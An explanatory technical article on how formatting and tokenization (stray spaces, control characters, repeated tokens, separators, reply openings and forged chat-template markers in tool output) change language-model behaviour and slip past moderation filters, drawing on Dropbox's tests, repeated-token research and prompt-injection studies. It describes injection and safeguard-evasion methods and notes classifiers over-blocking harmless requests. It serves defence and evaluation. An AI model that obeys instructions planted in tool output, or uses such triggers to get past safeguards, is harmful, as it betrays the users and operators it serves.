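# Formatting and Sentence Structure as Triggers of Unwanted Language Model Behaviour, and What Moderation Filters Miss

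## How a chat system reads text and where moderation checks it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests for dangerous help. Most companies also run separate moderation software that checks what users send and what the model writes, and blocks some of it.

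A chat system's response depends on the surface form of a request (its wording, punctuation, layout and language) as well as its meaning. Sometimes a change of form alone causes behaviour the developer did not want, and the feature that causes it is called a trigger. A trigger can be a misplaced line break, a conversation marker, a block of JSON (a common format for passing data between programs) or a sentence pattern. None of these contains a harmful word, so software that looks for harmful words misses them.

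Suppose a town runs a chat assistant on its website, and a resident types, "When does the library open on Sunday?" Following this message through the system shows where its form can make a difference.

### From characters to tokens

The question arrives as a string of characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, usually words, parts of words or symbols, and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a row of numbers for each integer and uses those rows for all further computation.

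A tokenizer's vocabulary determines where it splits text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may keep as a single token and another may split into "dog" and "s". Splitting the word lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog", but the model must then work out the plural from the "s".

Spacing affects tokenization more than most people would guess. Many modern tokenizers store "hello" and "hello" with a space in front as two distinct tokens. If the resident mistypes "library" as "lib rary", a person can still read it easily, but the tokenizer probably has no single entry for that sequence. It splits the sequence into pieces, perhaps "lib" and a fragment or two, none of them the token that stood for "library" before. Altıntaş and colleagues give a real case from Turkish, in which a spacing error in "gün sayısı" (day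 count) led the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 to return the pieces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The last two are Turkish words for moon and heat.

Tokens can change because the same text is split differently or because the text itself changes, and the difference matters when reading experiments. Any string can be spelled out exactly by a set of token sequences. For "dogs", the set could include the whole word, "dog" plus "s", and four single letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the sequence that the tokenizer returns by default the canonical tokenization. A person typing into a chat window can't choose a different sequence for the same string, but can change the string. Adding a space, for example, makes a new string with its own canonical tokenization.

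Altıntaş and colleagues measured what changes to the string cost a model. They trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers and gave them easy questions, such as one about the capital of France, in five languages. Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on the plain question − accuracy on the altered question) / accuracy on the plain question

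A model that falls from 80% to 40% has a relative drop of 0.5. Typing errors, stray spaces and similar noise caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other four languages. Decorative Unicode lettering, such as letters inside circles, caused a drop of 0.53. One model dropped only 0.11 on this lettering because its tokenizer first converts styled letters to plain ones. That conversion also prevents the model from faithfully representing or writing the styled forms.

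These were small models without chat training, answering multiple-choice questions, so the figures measure comprehension and give no direct evidence about refusals. Chat training probably helps with some of the difficulty. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), pretrained models could not produce coherent text from a prompt split into single characters until they had been fine-tuned on instructions. But that experiment changed only how the text was split, not the text itself. When Altıntaş and colleagues altered the text, much larger models with far longer training did only modestly better than the small ones.

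### The chat template and trained refusals

The town's assistant needs more than the question alone. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (who produced it) and a text. The *Concepts* page in AWS's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, describes the same structure for text that a customer submits to a safety check.

A chat template turns such a list into a single sequence of tokens for the model. It uses a fixed layout, with one marker before the system message, which holds the town's instructions to the assistant, another before the user's turn, which holds the library question, and a third to open the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, token by token, until it produces an end marker. The markers are typically reserved tokens, which are single tokens set aside for structure, and training leads the model to give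 text more or less authority depending on the marker in front of it. The town's instructions, the resident's question and any web page that a tool has fetched are all in the same sequence, separated only by markers.

Refusals come from this same process. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that will continue almost anything, including dangerous requests. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a polite decline, and usually add another round of training that rewards the better of several replies. Each step shifts the model's probabilities, so that after a request resembling the harmful samples, the most likely next tokens are the opening words of a refusal. The model learned to refuse from examples with particular wordings and layouts and doesn't check requests against a list of forbidden topics, so developers have to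 test how well it refuses harmful requests written in other forms.

Providers of generative AI services in China also have to test for excessive refusal. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for these services in effect since November 2025, names fine-tuning on annotated safety data as one measure that providers may adopt. Its reference methods call for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set covers subjects such as beliefs, history, gender and health, where a model with poor safety training might refuse an acceptable question. The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled model output to be free of the risks it lists, counting only the model's own output before any other processing.

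### What each moderation check receives

Moderation runs outside the model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that first evaluates the user's input against every policy the customer has configured, in parallel. If any policy requires a block, the service returns a prepared message and discards the model's output. Otherwise, it then evaluates the model's response. Such checks would cover both the library question and its answer, though not all checks examine the same material.

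| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | The characters of the prompt, the response or both | A match or no match |
| Toxicity classifier | Usually one piece of text, cut into the classifier's own tokens | A score, sometimes one for each category |
| Guard model | A prompt, a response or the two together, often with a description of the policy | A verdict such as safe or unsafe, often with a type of harm |
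| Chat model | The whole conversation in its chat template | Text, which may be a refusal |

A keyword filter blocks or flags text containing listed words or patterns. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that looks for exact matches. It has a ready-made list of profanities and accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each. The Chinese standard suggests at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. AWS gives competitors' names as one use for the custom list. If a bookshop listed "library" for this reason, its filter would stop the resident's question, and also a programmer's question about a software library, because it matches words regardless of meaning. It could also miss "lib rary" unless it fixes the spacing before looking for matches.

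Toxicity classifiers are trained models that score how rude, hateful or threatening a text is likely to seem. Deployed services often split this judgement into categories, such as hate and insults in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. Such a classifier can recognise an insult that isn't on any list. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) notes that small, fast classifiers tend to cover one narrow problem, such as toxicity alone. The library question would score close to zero. A polite request for dangerous instructions quite possibly would too, because the score depends partly on how polite the text is.

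A guard model checks whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. *ProGuard* (2025) traces these models back to proprietary services such as OpenAI Moderation and Perspective, which were followed by open models including LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. Many guard models are large language models that generate their verdicts as text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model that reads the whole text at once and assigns labels directly. It has 0.3 billion parameters, while competing models have 7 to 27 billion. By the developer's own measurements, its average F1 score on five sets of test prompts was 87.7 out of 100, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

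GLiGuard's input starts with a list of tasks and possible labels, with special markers between the items, followed by a separator and the text to be checked. A guard model therefore has a tokenizer and something like a template, like the chat model, and the two tokenizers may split the same sentence differently. In principle, formatting and sentence structure can cause errors in a guard model for the same reasons they do in the chat model.

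Some designs try to close that gap. *PGuard* (2026) contrasts external guards, which are separate models, with native guards, which use signals inside the protected model. A native guard at least starts from the representation that the chat model is using. The difference also affects speed, because chat services show a reply while the model is still producing it. An external guard that checks only the finished reply finds unsafe text only after the model has produced it, while one that checks during generation has to run repeatedly as the text grows.

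### Why a refusal and a block are different events

If the system refused the library question, the town's developer would need to know which part had declined it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on Claude, lists three possibilities. A classifier that monitors the reply can stop it, and a special field in the response then marks the refusal. The input can fail a validation check, which produces an error code. Or the model can write a refusal itself, which arrives as ordinary text with no flag.

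For the models covered in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can have another Claude model answer automatically when a classifier refuses a request, but not when the original model writes the refusal itself. A program can count the classifier's refusals from the special field, but a person or another classifier has to recognise refusals written in plain text.

Anthropic's recent releases show this separation unusually clearly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has classifiers, described as "separate AI systems", that stop the model from responding to requests in certain areas. Mythos, for approved organisations, has some of those safeguards lifted. The company could assess the June model's behaviour once, on Mythos 5, and expect similar results for Fable 5, while outside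 testers attacked Fable's classifiers separately for more than 1,000 hours. The November 2026 versions keep the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Either the chat model or the classifier may fail to stop a harmful request that the other would catch. They also make separate mistakes with harmless text. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and acknowledged at launch that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, an error that retraining the chat model would not fix.

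### Two questions and three situations

Whether a formatting trigger changes the model's behaviour is therefore a separate question from whether it changes the text the filter receives.

Results for the model do not establish how well the filter works, or vice versa. To study the model, researchers send it the same requests in different forms and compare the refusal rate (the share of requests it declines) or the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which an attacker reaches the goal). To study a filter, they count the harmful texts it flags and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. A single test of the whole system makes it hard to separate the two. When an input check blocks a prompt, the tester does not learn what the model would have written, and when the model refuses, a response check has only a refusal to examine. GLiGuard counts a response as safe if it detects a refusal.

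Formatting can also cause a filter to block harmless requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, one kind of classifier refusal is commonly caused by prompts that ask for JSON output with a field for the model's reasoning. The classifier guards against attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, but a developer may have wanted the field only to keep tidy records. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead.

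Three situations give different answers to the two questions, and accounts of "filter-proof" formatting often run them together.

A plainly worded harmful request may be put in a harmless format, such as a JSON record. This might make the model less likely to refuse if its safety training included few requests in that format. But the wording is unchanged, so a keyword filter may still catch it. The model's compliance is therefore not evidence that moderation would have let the request through.

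In other cases every word of the input is harmless. Suppose the town's assistant fetches a web page about opening hours, and the page includes an instruction for any assistant to end its answer with a weather report. This is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that the model was only meant to read as data. A keyword filter and a toxicity classifier both receive the sentence unaltered, and they correctly find no listed words and nothing rude. A longer word list will not help, because the fault lies in how the model treats the sentence. A guard model might do better if its policy covers misplaced instructions and it receives enough of the conversation to tell where the sentence came from.

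In the remaining case, the form of a harmful text hides its meaning from the classifier, and the danger depends on whether the chat model can still understand it. If neither system understands it, little harm follows. But Altıntaş and colleagues cite earlier work by Geh and colleagues in which unusual tokenizations kept a text's meaning while getting past both safety training and guard models. For altered characters, the usual fix is to convert text to a standard form before checking it, much as the tokenizer that turned styled letters into plain ones did. It makes sense to give the chat model the converted text too, so that the filter and the model work from the same version.

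## Delimiters and control characters in a question-answering prompt

In 2023 the file-storage company Dropbox was testing two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for answering questions about documents. Its security engineers noticed that a harmless question accompanied by a long run of control characters could make the models stop following the application's instructions. A control character represents an action, such as a backspace or a return to the start of the line, rather than a visible letter. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reported the tests that July. Both models are now obsolete. Researchers have since worked out much of the likely cause.

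The application built each prompt from a template that began with instructions to answer only from the supplied context, to give a fixed "I don't know" reply when the context didn't contain the answer, and to follow no new instructions after that point. The context came next, which might be the text of a PDF, followed by the user's question between two sets of three backticks. The backticks were delimiters meant to show the model where the user's text began and ended. Like the markers in a chat template, they are only tokens in the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the boundary. Conversation markers forged inside tool output exploit the same weakness.

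### Real and written backspaces

The simplest test used no template. The engineers put two questions in one message, one about the name of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and one about the meaning of life, with control characters between them. GPT-3.5 answered both questions when they used a single carriage return, but only the second when they used 350 or more.

On a terminal, a carriage return moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so new text prints over the old. Perhaps the model was treating the first question as overwritten. If so, backspaces should have much the same effect, so the engineers tried those next. They had to send the backspaces in JSON, which can represent the character in two ways.

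JSON puts text between quotation marks, so a quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash in front of it to show that it doesn't end the string. JSON also uses the backslash to write control characters, such as `\r` for a carriage return and `\b` for a backspace, so an ordinary backslash is written as two. Programmers call this escaping. The receiving program reverses it before the text reaches the tokenizer, so `\b` becomes one invisible backspace character, while `\\b` becomes two visible characters, a backslash and the letter b, which is how a programmer would write a backspace in source code.

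| In the JSON request | What the model receives | Number sent | GPT-3.5's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\r` | A real carriage return | 350 | Second question only |
| `\b` | A real backspace | 4,000 | Both questions |
| `\\b` | A backslash and the letter b | 450 | Second question only |

This is the opposite of what the overwriting theory predicts. Real backspaces had no effect even when they nearly filled GPT-3.5's 4,096-token limit, while a pair of printable characters that can't erase anything produced the effect.

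### Meaning, length and repetition

The tests with the full template give another reason to doubt that anything was being erased. Breitenbach and colleagues kept the context as "Hello, this is a test." and put increasing numbers of written backspaces before six questions. They started with 331, the number of characters that preceded the question in the prompt. If each backspace had deleted one character, the instructions would have been gone. But when asked to name a 1982 science fiction film, GPT-3.5 still replied "I don't know", as the instructions required. With 256 extra backspaces it answered *Tron*. The question about the meaning of life took 2,048 extra. With 3,500 extra, the replies were unrelated to anything in the prompt. "What is this?" produced an answer about a cubic polynomial, and a request for the prompt's first 100 words produced digits of π.

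So the effect grew with the length of the run, but length alone isn't enough, since 4,000 real backspaces didn't work. Dropbox's *llm-security* (2023), a public collection of code and results, has a more systematic test from that August. The test used the two-question layout with 926 short sequences and searched for the smallest number of copies that made the model skip the first question. For GPT-3.5, a space followed by one particular capital letter needed 124 copies. A space and a lower-case "a" needed 272, the carriage return 432 and the written backspace 544. Each copy was a single token, so these runs are directly comparable in length, and the ordinary letters were stronger triggers than the control characters that started the investigation. GPT-4 needed at least 1,728 copies of any sequence in the published results. The thresholds weren't very stable, since the carriage return and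 the written backspace had both worked at lower counts in the July post.

Repeating a whole word had a similar effect. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) put 16,000 copies of "dog" between the same two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second with one sentence, repeated until it ran out of space. They concluded that repeated tokens caused this behaviour, whatever the tokens meant.

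Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, explain why repetition might do this. As a model works, it updates each token's row of numbers, its representation, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The mixing weights, called attention, add up to 1. If a model gave equal attention to *k* tokens of instructions and *n* copies of a word, the instructions' share would be

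*k* / (*k* + *n*)

If attention were divided equally among 50 tokens of instructions and 450 copies of a word, the instructions would receive one tenth of it. Real attention is not divided equally, but Yona and colleagues prove a related result for attention in general. As the number of copies, *n*, grows, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the same word with nothing before it.

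Repeating a token many times causes trouble because models treat the first token of a text specially. Later tokens give it a large share of their attention whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink that seems to help models write fluently. In Meta's Llama 2, the first layer identifies the opening token using parts that attend to any token different from the current one. The opening token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which marks it as the first. A token deep inside a long run of copies has almost nothing but copies of itself to attend to, so it gets the same mark. One or two neurons then amplify the marked tokens, and later layers attend to the copies as if each one began the text.

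When the researchers switched those neurons off, the amplified signal shrank sharply for both repeated words and the true first token. This is good causal evidence for the models they tested, versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Producing a sink took about 450 repeats in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3. GPT-3.5's internals aren't public, so the evidence that it works the same way is that it behaves similarly. The similarity is fairly close, since the effect builds up with length, doesn't depend on meaning and varies from token to token. Some words never produced a sink in Llama 2 however often they were repeated, and the real backspace may have been a similar exception in GPT-3.5.

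### What OpenAI changed, and newer models

In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that repetition could make ChatGPT models write out passages memorised from their training data, some with personal information. By then OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that contained many copies of a single token. Breitenbach and Wood found that repeated phrases of several tokens still worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the company on 24 January 2024. Five days later the filter was blocking those as well. OpenAI also limited how long a request could run, after Dropbox reported that a short request for endless repetition could keep GPT-4 running for more than ten minutes.

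OpenAI's filter responded to a pattern in the text rather than its vocabulary. A keyword filter would have found nothing to flag in 16,000 repetitions of "dog". But Yona and colleagues showed that some sequences without exact repeats also produce sinks, so a repetition filter catches only some of the inputs that cause them. Their repair holds the responsible neuron at its ordinary value after the first token. This changed three models' scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points in either direction. They acknowledge that it doesn't remove the underlying weakness, which comes from the way these models read text in order.

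Evidence on current models is indirect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on four-digit multiplication with irrelevant filler text in the prompt. When the prompt included ten worked examples, most kinds of filler severely hurt performance. If animal names made up a quarter or more of the filler, the model stopped giving short answers like those in the examples and wrote so much that the server timed out. On another arithmetic test, filler made no difference. Meaningless text can evidently still disrupt a large, recent model, but this experiment had no instructions for the filler to override, so it can't show whether Dropbox's result would recur.

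*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested invisible characters more directly, putting harmful requests to five open models in seven altered forms. The models could still read most requests with invisible Unicode characters inserted, but whether the characters made compliance more likely varied by model. With heavier alterations, such as encoded text, harmful compliance fell almost to zero because the models no longer understood the requests, so a tester who counted only harmful answers would have wrongly concluded that the models were behaving safely.

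### One character between examples

Delimiters can do damage in everyday use, with no run of characters and no attacker. Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show the kind of answer they want, and they have to separate the examples with something. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. These are the highest and lowest scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each:

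| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

With a question mark between the examples, GPT-4o scored only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, almost nine times the size of the smallest Llama tested, still had a gap of 16 points. The choice of separator could put any of the three small models at the top of the ranking.

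The gap between the best and worst of 30 attempts measures extremes, so it makes the problem look larger than it usually is. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark was an outlier. The gap also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen's gap was just 1.8 points. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) compared commas, semicolons and vertical bars between list items and found no notable difference, possibly because all three are common list separators.

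Low scores can also come from the grading. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared models across several prompt layouts. When a layout asked for JSON, Microsoft's Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its replies with the marks that set off a block of code. The grading program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and measured accuracy was 0.7%, so the score didn't measure what Phi-4 knew. In the same tests, layout hardly affected Qwen-2.5-72B.

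Su and colleagues have some evidence that separators affect how a model processes text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys and values and asked it to look one up. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention to the correct key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator was both the simplest fix and the most useful. Averaged over separators, it raised scores by 1.5 to 27.9 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on data with varied separators did not help, possibly because the data contained no worked examples to separate.

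### Whitespace before and after the reply begins

Whitespace at the end of a prompt can be just as disruptive. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters 164 programming problems and added only spaces, tabs or line breaks after each one. The share it solved at the first attempt ranged from 0% to 34%. This happens because tokenizers often store a line break and the spaces that follow it as one token. If a prompt ends partway through such a group, the model has to continue from a split that was rare in its training data.

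The clearest safety result involves whitespace in the model's reply. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant. They gave it 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The prompts used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels and no chat template. The researchers wrote the first few tokens of the reply and let the model continue. They sampled eight replies to each request and used WildGuard to judge them.

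Two of the openings were "Okay," preceded by different characters. One began with a space, and the other with a single token made up of a full stop and two line breaks.

| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| Space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| Full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

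The rise from 38.3% to 81.9% is the difference between two supplied reply openings. When the model began its own replies, the rate was between those figures, so one opening weakened its refusals and the other strengthened them.

This probably comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training, texts in which a model thinks through a problem before it answers. After the paragraph break, Olmo tended to continue in that style, restating what the user was asking and, for an unsafe request, often noting that it was illegal. After the space, its replies were much shorter and more often went straight to an answer. In two Qwen3 base models, however, the paragraph-break opening reduced refusals of unsafe requests, so it isn't a reliable safety measure.

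Users of an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the assistant's reply, and chat training changes how a model begins. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which safety training mostly altered the first few tokens of a response, so the opening probably matters in finished assistants too. In this experiment, only a moderation check on the reply could have detected anything, because the user's message was identical in every row of the table.

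### Cleaning the input, and what it costs

Breitenbach and colleagues recommended that developers clean user input to suit the model and the application. For something like the town's library assistant, the steps might be:

1. Decode the JSON once and clean the result. The escaped form of a written backspace, `\\b`, contains the escaped form of a real one, `\b`, so a search through the raw request can easily confuse them.
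2. Convert equivalent forms to a single one. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently, and Unicode can encode some accented letters in more than one way. Stronger conversion also turns decorative letters into plain ones.
3. Remove control characters and invisible characters that the application has no use for. A question about opening hours may need line breaks, but it doesn't need backspaces.
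4. Count repeated tokens and phrases using the model's own tokenizer, and reject or shorten long runs. Dropbox suggests that statistics on how often each character occurs may be more reliable than a list of known sequences. A limit on the length of the reply contains the cost of any run that gets through.
5. Put the cleaned question into the template last. If it happens to contain the delimiter, choose a different one or send the question as a separate message.

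The moderation checks should also run on the cleaned text, since even the spacing between letters can change a classifier's result. The cleaning rules don't have to classify content. In *enclawed*, a security framework for AI assistants, Metere (2026) deliberately keeps the prompt filter to a thin layer of keywords and patterns and leaves deeper classification to guard models such as Llama Guard.

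The same steps can damage source code. A rule that deletes the written backspace `\b` would turn the Windows path `C:\backup` into `C:ackup`. In many search patterns `\b` marks the edge of a word, and without it a search for "cat" also finds "category". Python depends on indentation, so collapsing repeated spaces can break a program or change what it does. If a developer asks why a script fails on Linux, the answer may be a stray carriage return that the cleaning step has removed. Outside code, strong Unicode conversion changes x² to x2, deleting invisible characters can misspell Persian words that use one to separate their parts, and a limit on repetition may reject a table full of zeros.

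Breitenbach and colleagues saw this problem and suggested separate modes, including one that accepts every character the model can take. A coding assistant could use that mode and rely on the limits on repetition and reply length. It could also replace unusual control characters with visible labels. This preserves the information, but the model might copy a label into the code it writes. Neither mode would help with the line breaks and spaces that changed scores in the later experiments, because ordinary text is full of them. For these, the developer has to choose one layout, name the separators in the prompt and measure how the model behaves when the layout changes.

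## Conversation markers forged inside tool output

An agent is a model that can call tools, for example to fetch a web page, and act on the results. In the town's assistant, only the chat template's markers separate a fetched page from the town's instructions and the resident's question. But a web page can contain any text, including a forged marker. The model may then treat the text after it as a new message from the resident, or even from the town.

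A conversation marker usually has a reserved token, whereas the backticks in Dropbox's prompt were delimiters made of ordinary characters. During chat training, the reserved token appears only where one message ends and another begins. A forged marker might therefore work because it looks like a real one, or because the tokenizer turns it into the reserved token. If the token is the cause, developers can fix much of the problem in the tokenizer.

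Early work on forged markers couldn't separate the effect of their text from the effect of their tokens. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, pointed out that a chat template is a fixed format that the model has to follow but the user doesn't. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared turning marker strings into reserved tokens with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, brought the comparison to a wider audience. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, wrapped injected instructions in forged templates and raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, from 5.18% to 32.05%. The forged versions differed from the plain ones in both text and tokens.

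### One string, two encodings

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, kept the text fixed and changed only the tokens. The marker that opens a turn in Alibaba's Qwen3 models has twelve characters. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, passes those characters to the model as one reserved token, even when they come from a tool result. A tokenizer can also encode them as six subwords, the ordinary pieces used for other text. Both encodings decode to the same twelve characters. The attacker controls only the characters, so whoever runs the server chooses which encoding the model receives.

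The test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which each case pairs a user's task with a tool response containing an injected instruction. In "direct harm" cases the instruction is to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases it is to send out the user's private data. For each model, the researchers used one fixed block of forged markers that made the instruction look like a system message. An attack succeeded if the model's next reply called the attacker's tool. They encoded every case in three ways:

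| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool response |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved tokens | Normal encoding |
| Split | Ordinary subwords | Normal encoding |
| Matched | Reserved tokens | Some ordinary words split, to make the prompt as long as in Split |

All three prompts decode to identical bytes. Reserved and Split would seem to be enough for the comparison, but splitting the markers has two effects. It removes the reserved tokens, and it also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, depending on the model. The extra tokens might weaken the attack on their own. Matched keeps the reserved tokens and adds exactly as many extra tokens by breaking up ordinary words, so a difference between Matched and Split has to come from the markers. Zhan and colleagues call this difference the identity gap:

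identity gap = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

ASR is the attack success rate. If anything, the method understates the gap between Matched and Split. Matched uses word fragments that the tokenizer would never normally produce, while Split uses the normal encoding for the marker's characters. If these fragments confuse the model, that would lower success in Matched and shrink the gap.

### What the reserved token adds

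On the direct-harm cases, Llama-3.1-8B called the attacker's tool 98.2% of the time in Reserved, 97.8% in Matched and 39.7% in Split. The first two figures are nearly equal, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. The identity gap is the difference between Matched and Split, which use exactly the same text with and without the reserved tokens, and it is about 58 points.

| Model, direct harm | Reserved | Matched | Split | No markers | Identity gap |
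|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |

The "No markers" column shows results for the same instruction with the roles written as plain words. Llama-3.1 followed the instruction less often with split markers than with no markers, so resembling the template did not help the attacker on that model. In data-stealing cases, the gaps were similar for the first three models, between 39 and 66 points, and there was no gap for Qwen3-8B.

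Matched may not be a fair comparison for Split, because Split breaks up the marker itself and Matched breaks up words some 25 tokens earlier. To test this, the researchers moved the extra tokens right next to the marker. On Llama-3.1, splitting the text just after the first marker lowered the attacker's score by 14.5 points, but the gap stayed above 40. Results for the other models hardly changed. New samples of cases and a second program for running the models gave much the same results.

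### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Qwen3-8B followed the forged message in 75.3% of cases even when the markers were split into ordinary subwords, compared with 20.4% when there were no markers. Most of the attack's effect on this model came from the visible text. Capitalising one letter in each split marker cut the success rate by 39 points, but changed it by less than 10 points on the four other models tested.

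Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a setting in its chat template turns this off. Zhan and colleagues ran the same cases both ways:

| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Split | 74.7% | 35.7% |
| Identity gap | 8.8 | 49.8 |

Without reasoning, the split markers lost about half their effect, mostly because the model more often called no tool. The reserved tokens worked as well as before. Reasoning seems to help the attacker by letting Qwen3-8B infer that a split marker is meant to start a new message, which it then obeys, while a reserved token has the same effect without that inference. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern less strongly, with a gap of 17.6 points with reasoning and 34.7 without.

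The 8-point gap also depends on which forged message is used. Two other blocks of markers produced gaps of −0.3 and 18.8 points on Qwen3-8B, while the gaps on Llama-3.1 stayed between 55 and 62 points. A developer who tested Qwen3-8B with only one block could conclude that reserved tokens make no difference or that they matter a lot, depending on the block.

### An earlier test that found no effect

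In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had already split markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B. This lowered the probability of the attacker's intended tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%, whereas removing the markers' brackets lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag and doesn't need the special tokens.

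When Zhan and colleagues split markers into characters on their own cases, the attack's success rate fell by 54 points on the same model. They then measured a probability, as the earlier study had. They forced the reply to begin with a tool call and recorded how likely the model was to name the attacker's tool. This probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, but from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama-3.1.

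Both results for Qwen3-8B can be true because they measure different things. Once the reply has begun with a tool call, the model only has to choose which tool, and Qwen3-8B put almost all the probability on one. In a full reply, the model can also call no tool, and this accounted for most of the attack's losses when reasoning was off. Deng and colleagues had also kept only cases in which the attack worked, so their measure started at its maximum. The repeat may not match their measurement exactly, since their text describes the probability of the token that opens a tool call, not that of the tool's name. Still, a measure that starts at 100.00% and doesn't change on one model is weak evidence that reserved tokens don't matter.

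Their conclusion about tag-like text does hold up fairly well for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning on. It doesn't extend to the other three models.

### A single row of numbers

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the reserved token's authority comes from its vector (the row of numbers the model looks up for it). In all 510 direct-harm cases in the benchmark, they left every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the positions of the forged markers.

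| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's subwords | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| *For comparison: markers split into subwords* | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama-3.1, replacing a marker's vector with the average of its subwords' vectors lowered the success rate by about 40 points. The prompt's length and all its other tokens stayed the same, so length can't explain the drop, and a large part of the effect depends on the vector. More surprisingly, the vector of another reserved token worked almost as well as the original, even though that token normally marks calls to built-in tools and has nothing to do with starting a system message. The model may be responding to a general sign that a new part of the conversation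 has begun, and getting the details from the surrounding words.

An ordinary token's vector also restored the whole effect on Llama-3.1, so the effect doesn't require a reserved token. It depends on whether the vector resembles those the model has learned to treat as boundaries. On Qwen3-8B, neither ordinary replacement closed the gap, but the gap was only about 5 points in this run, so there was little to explain.

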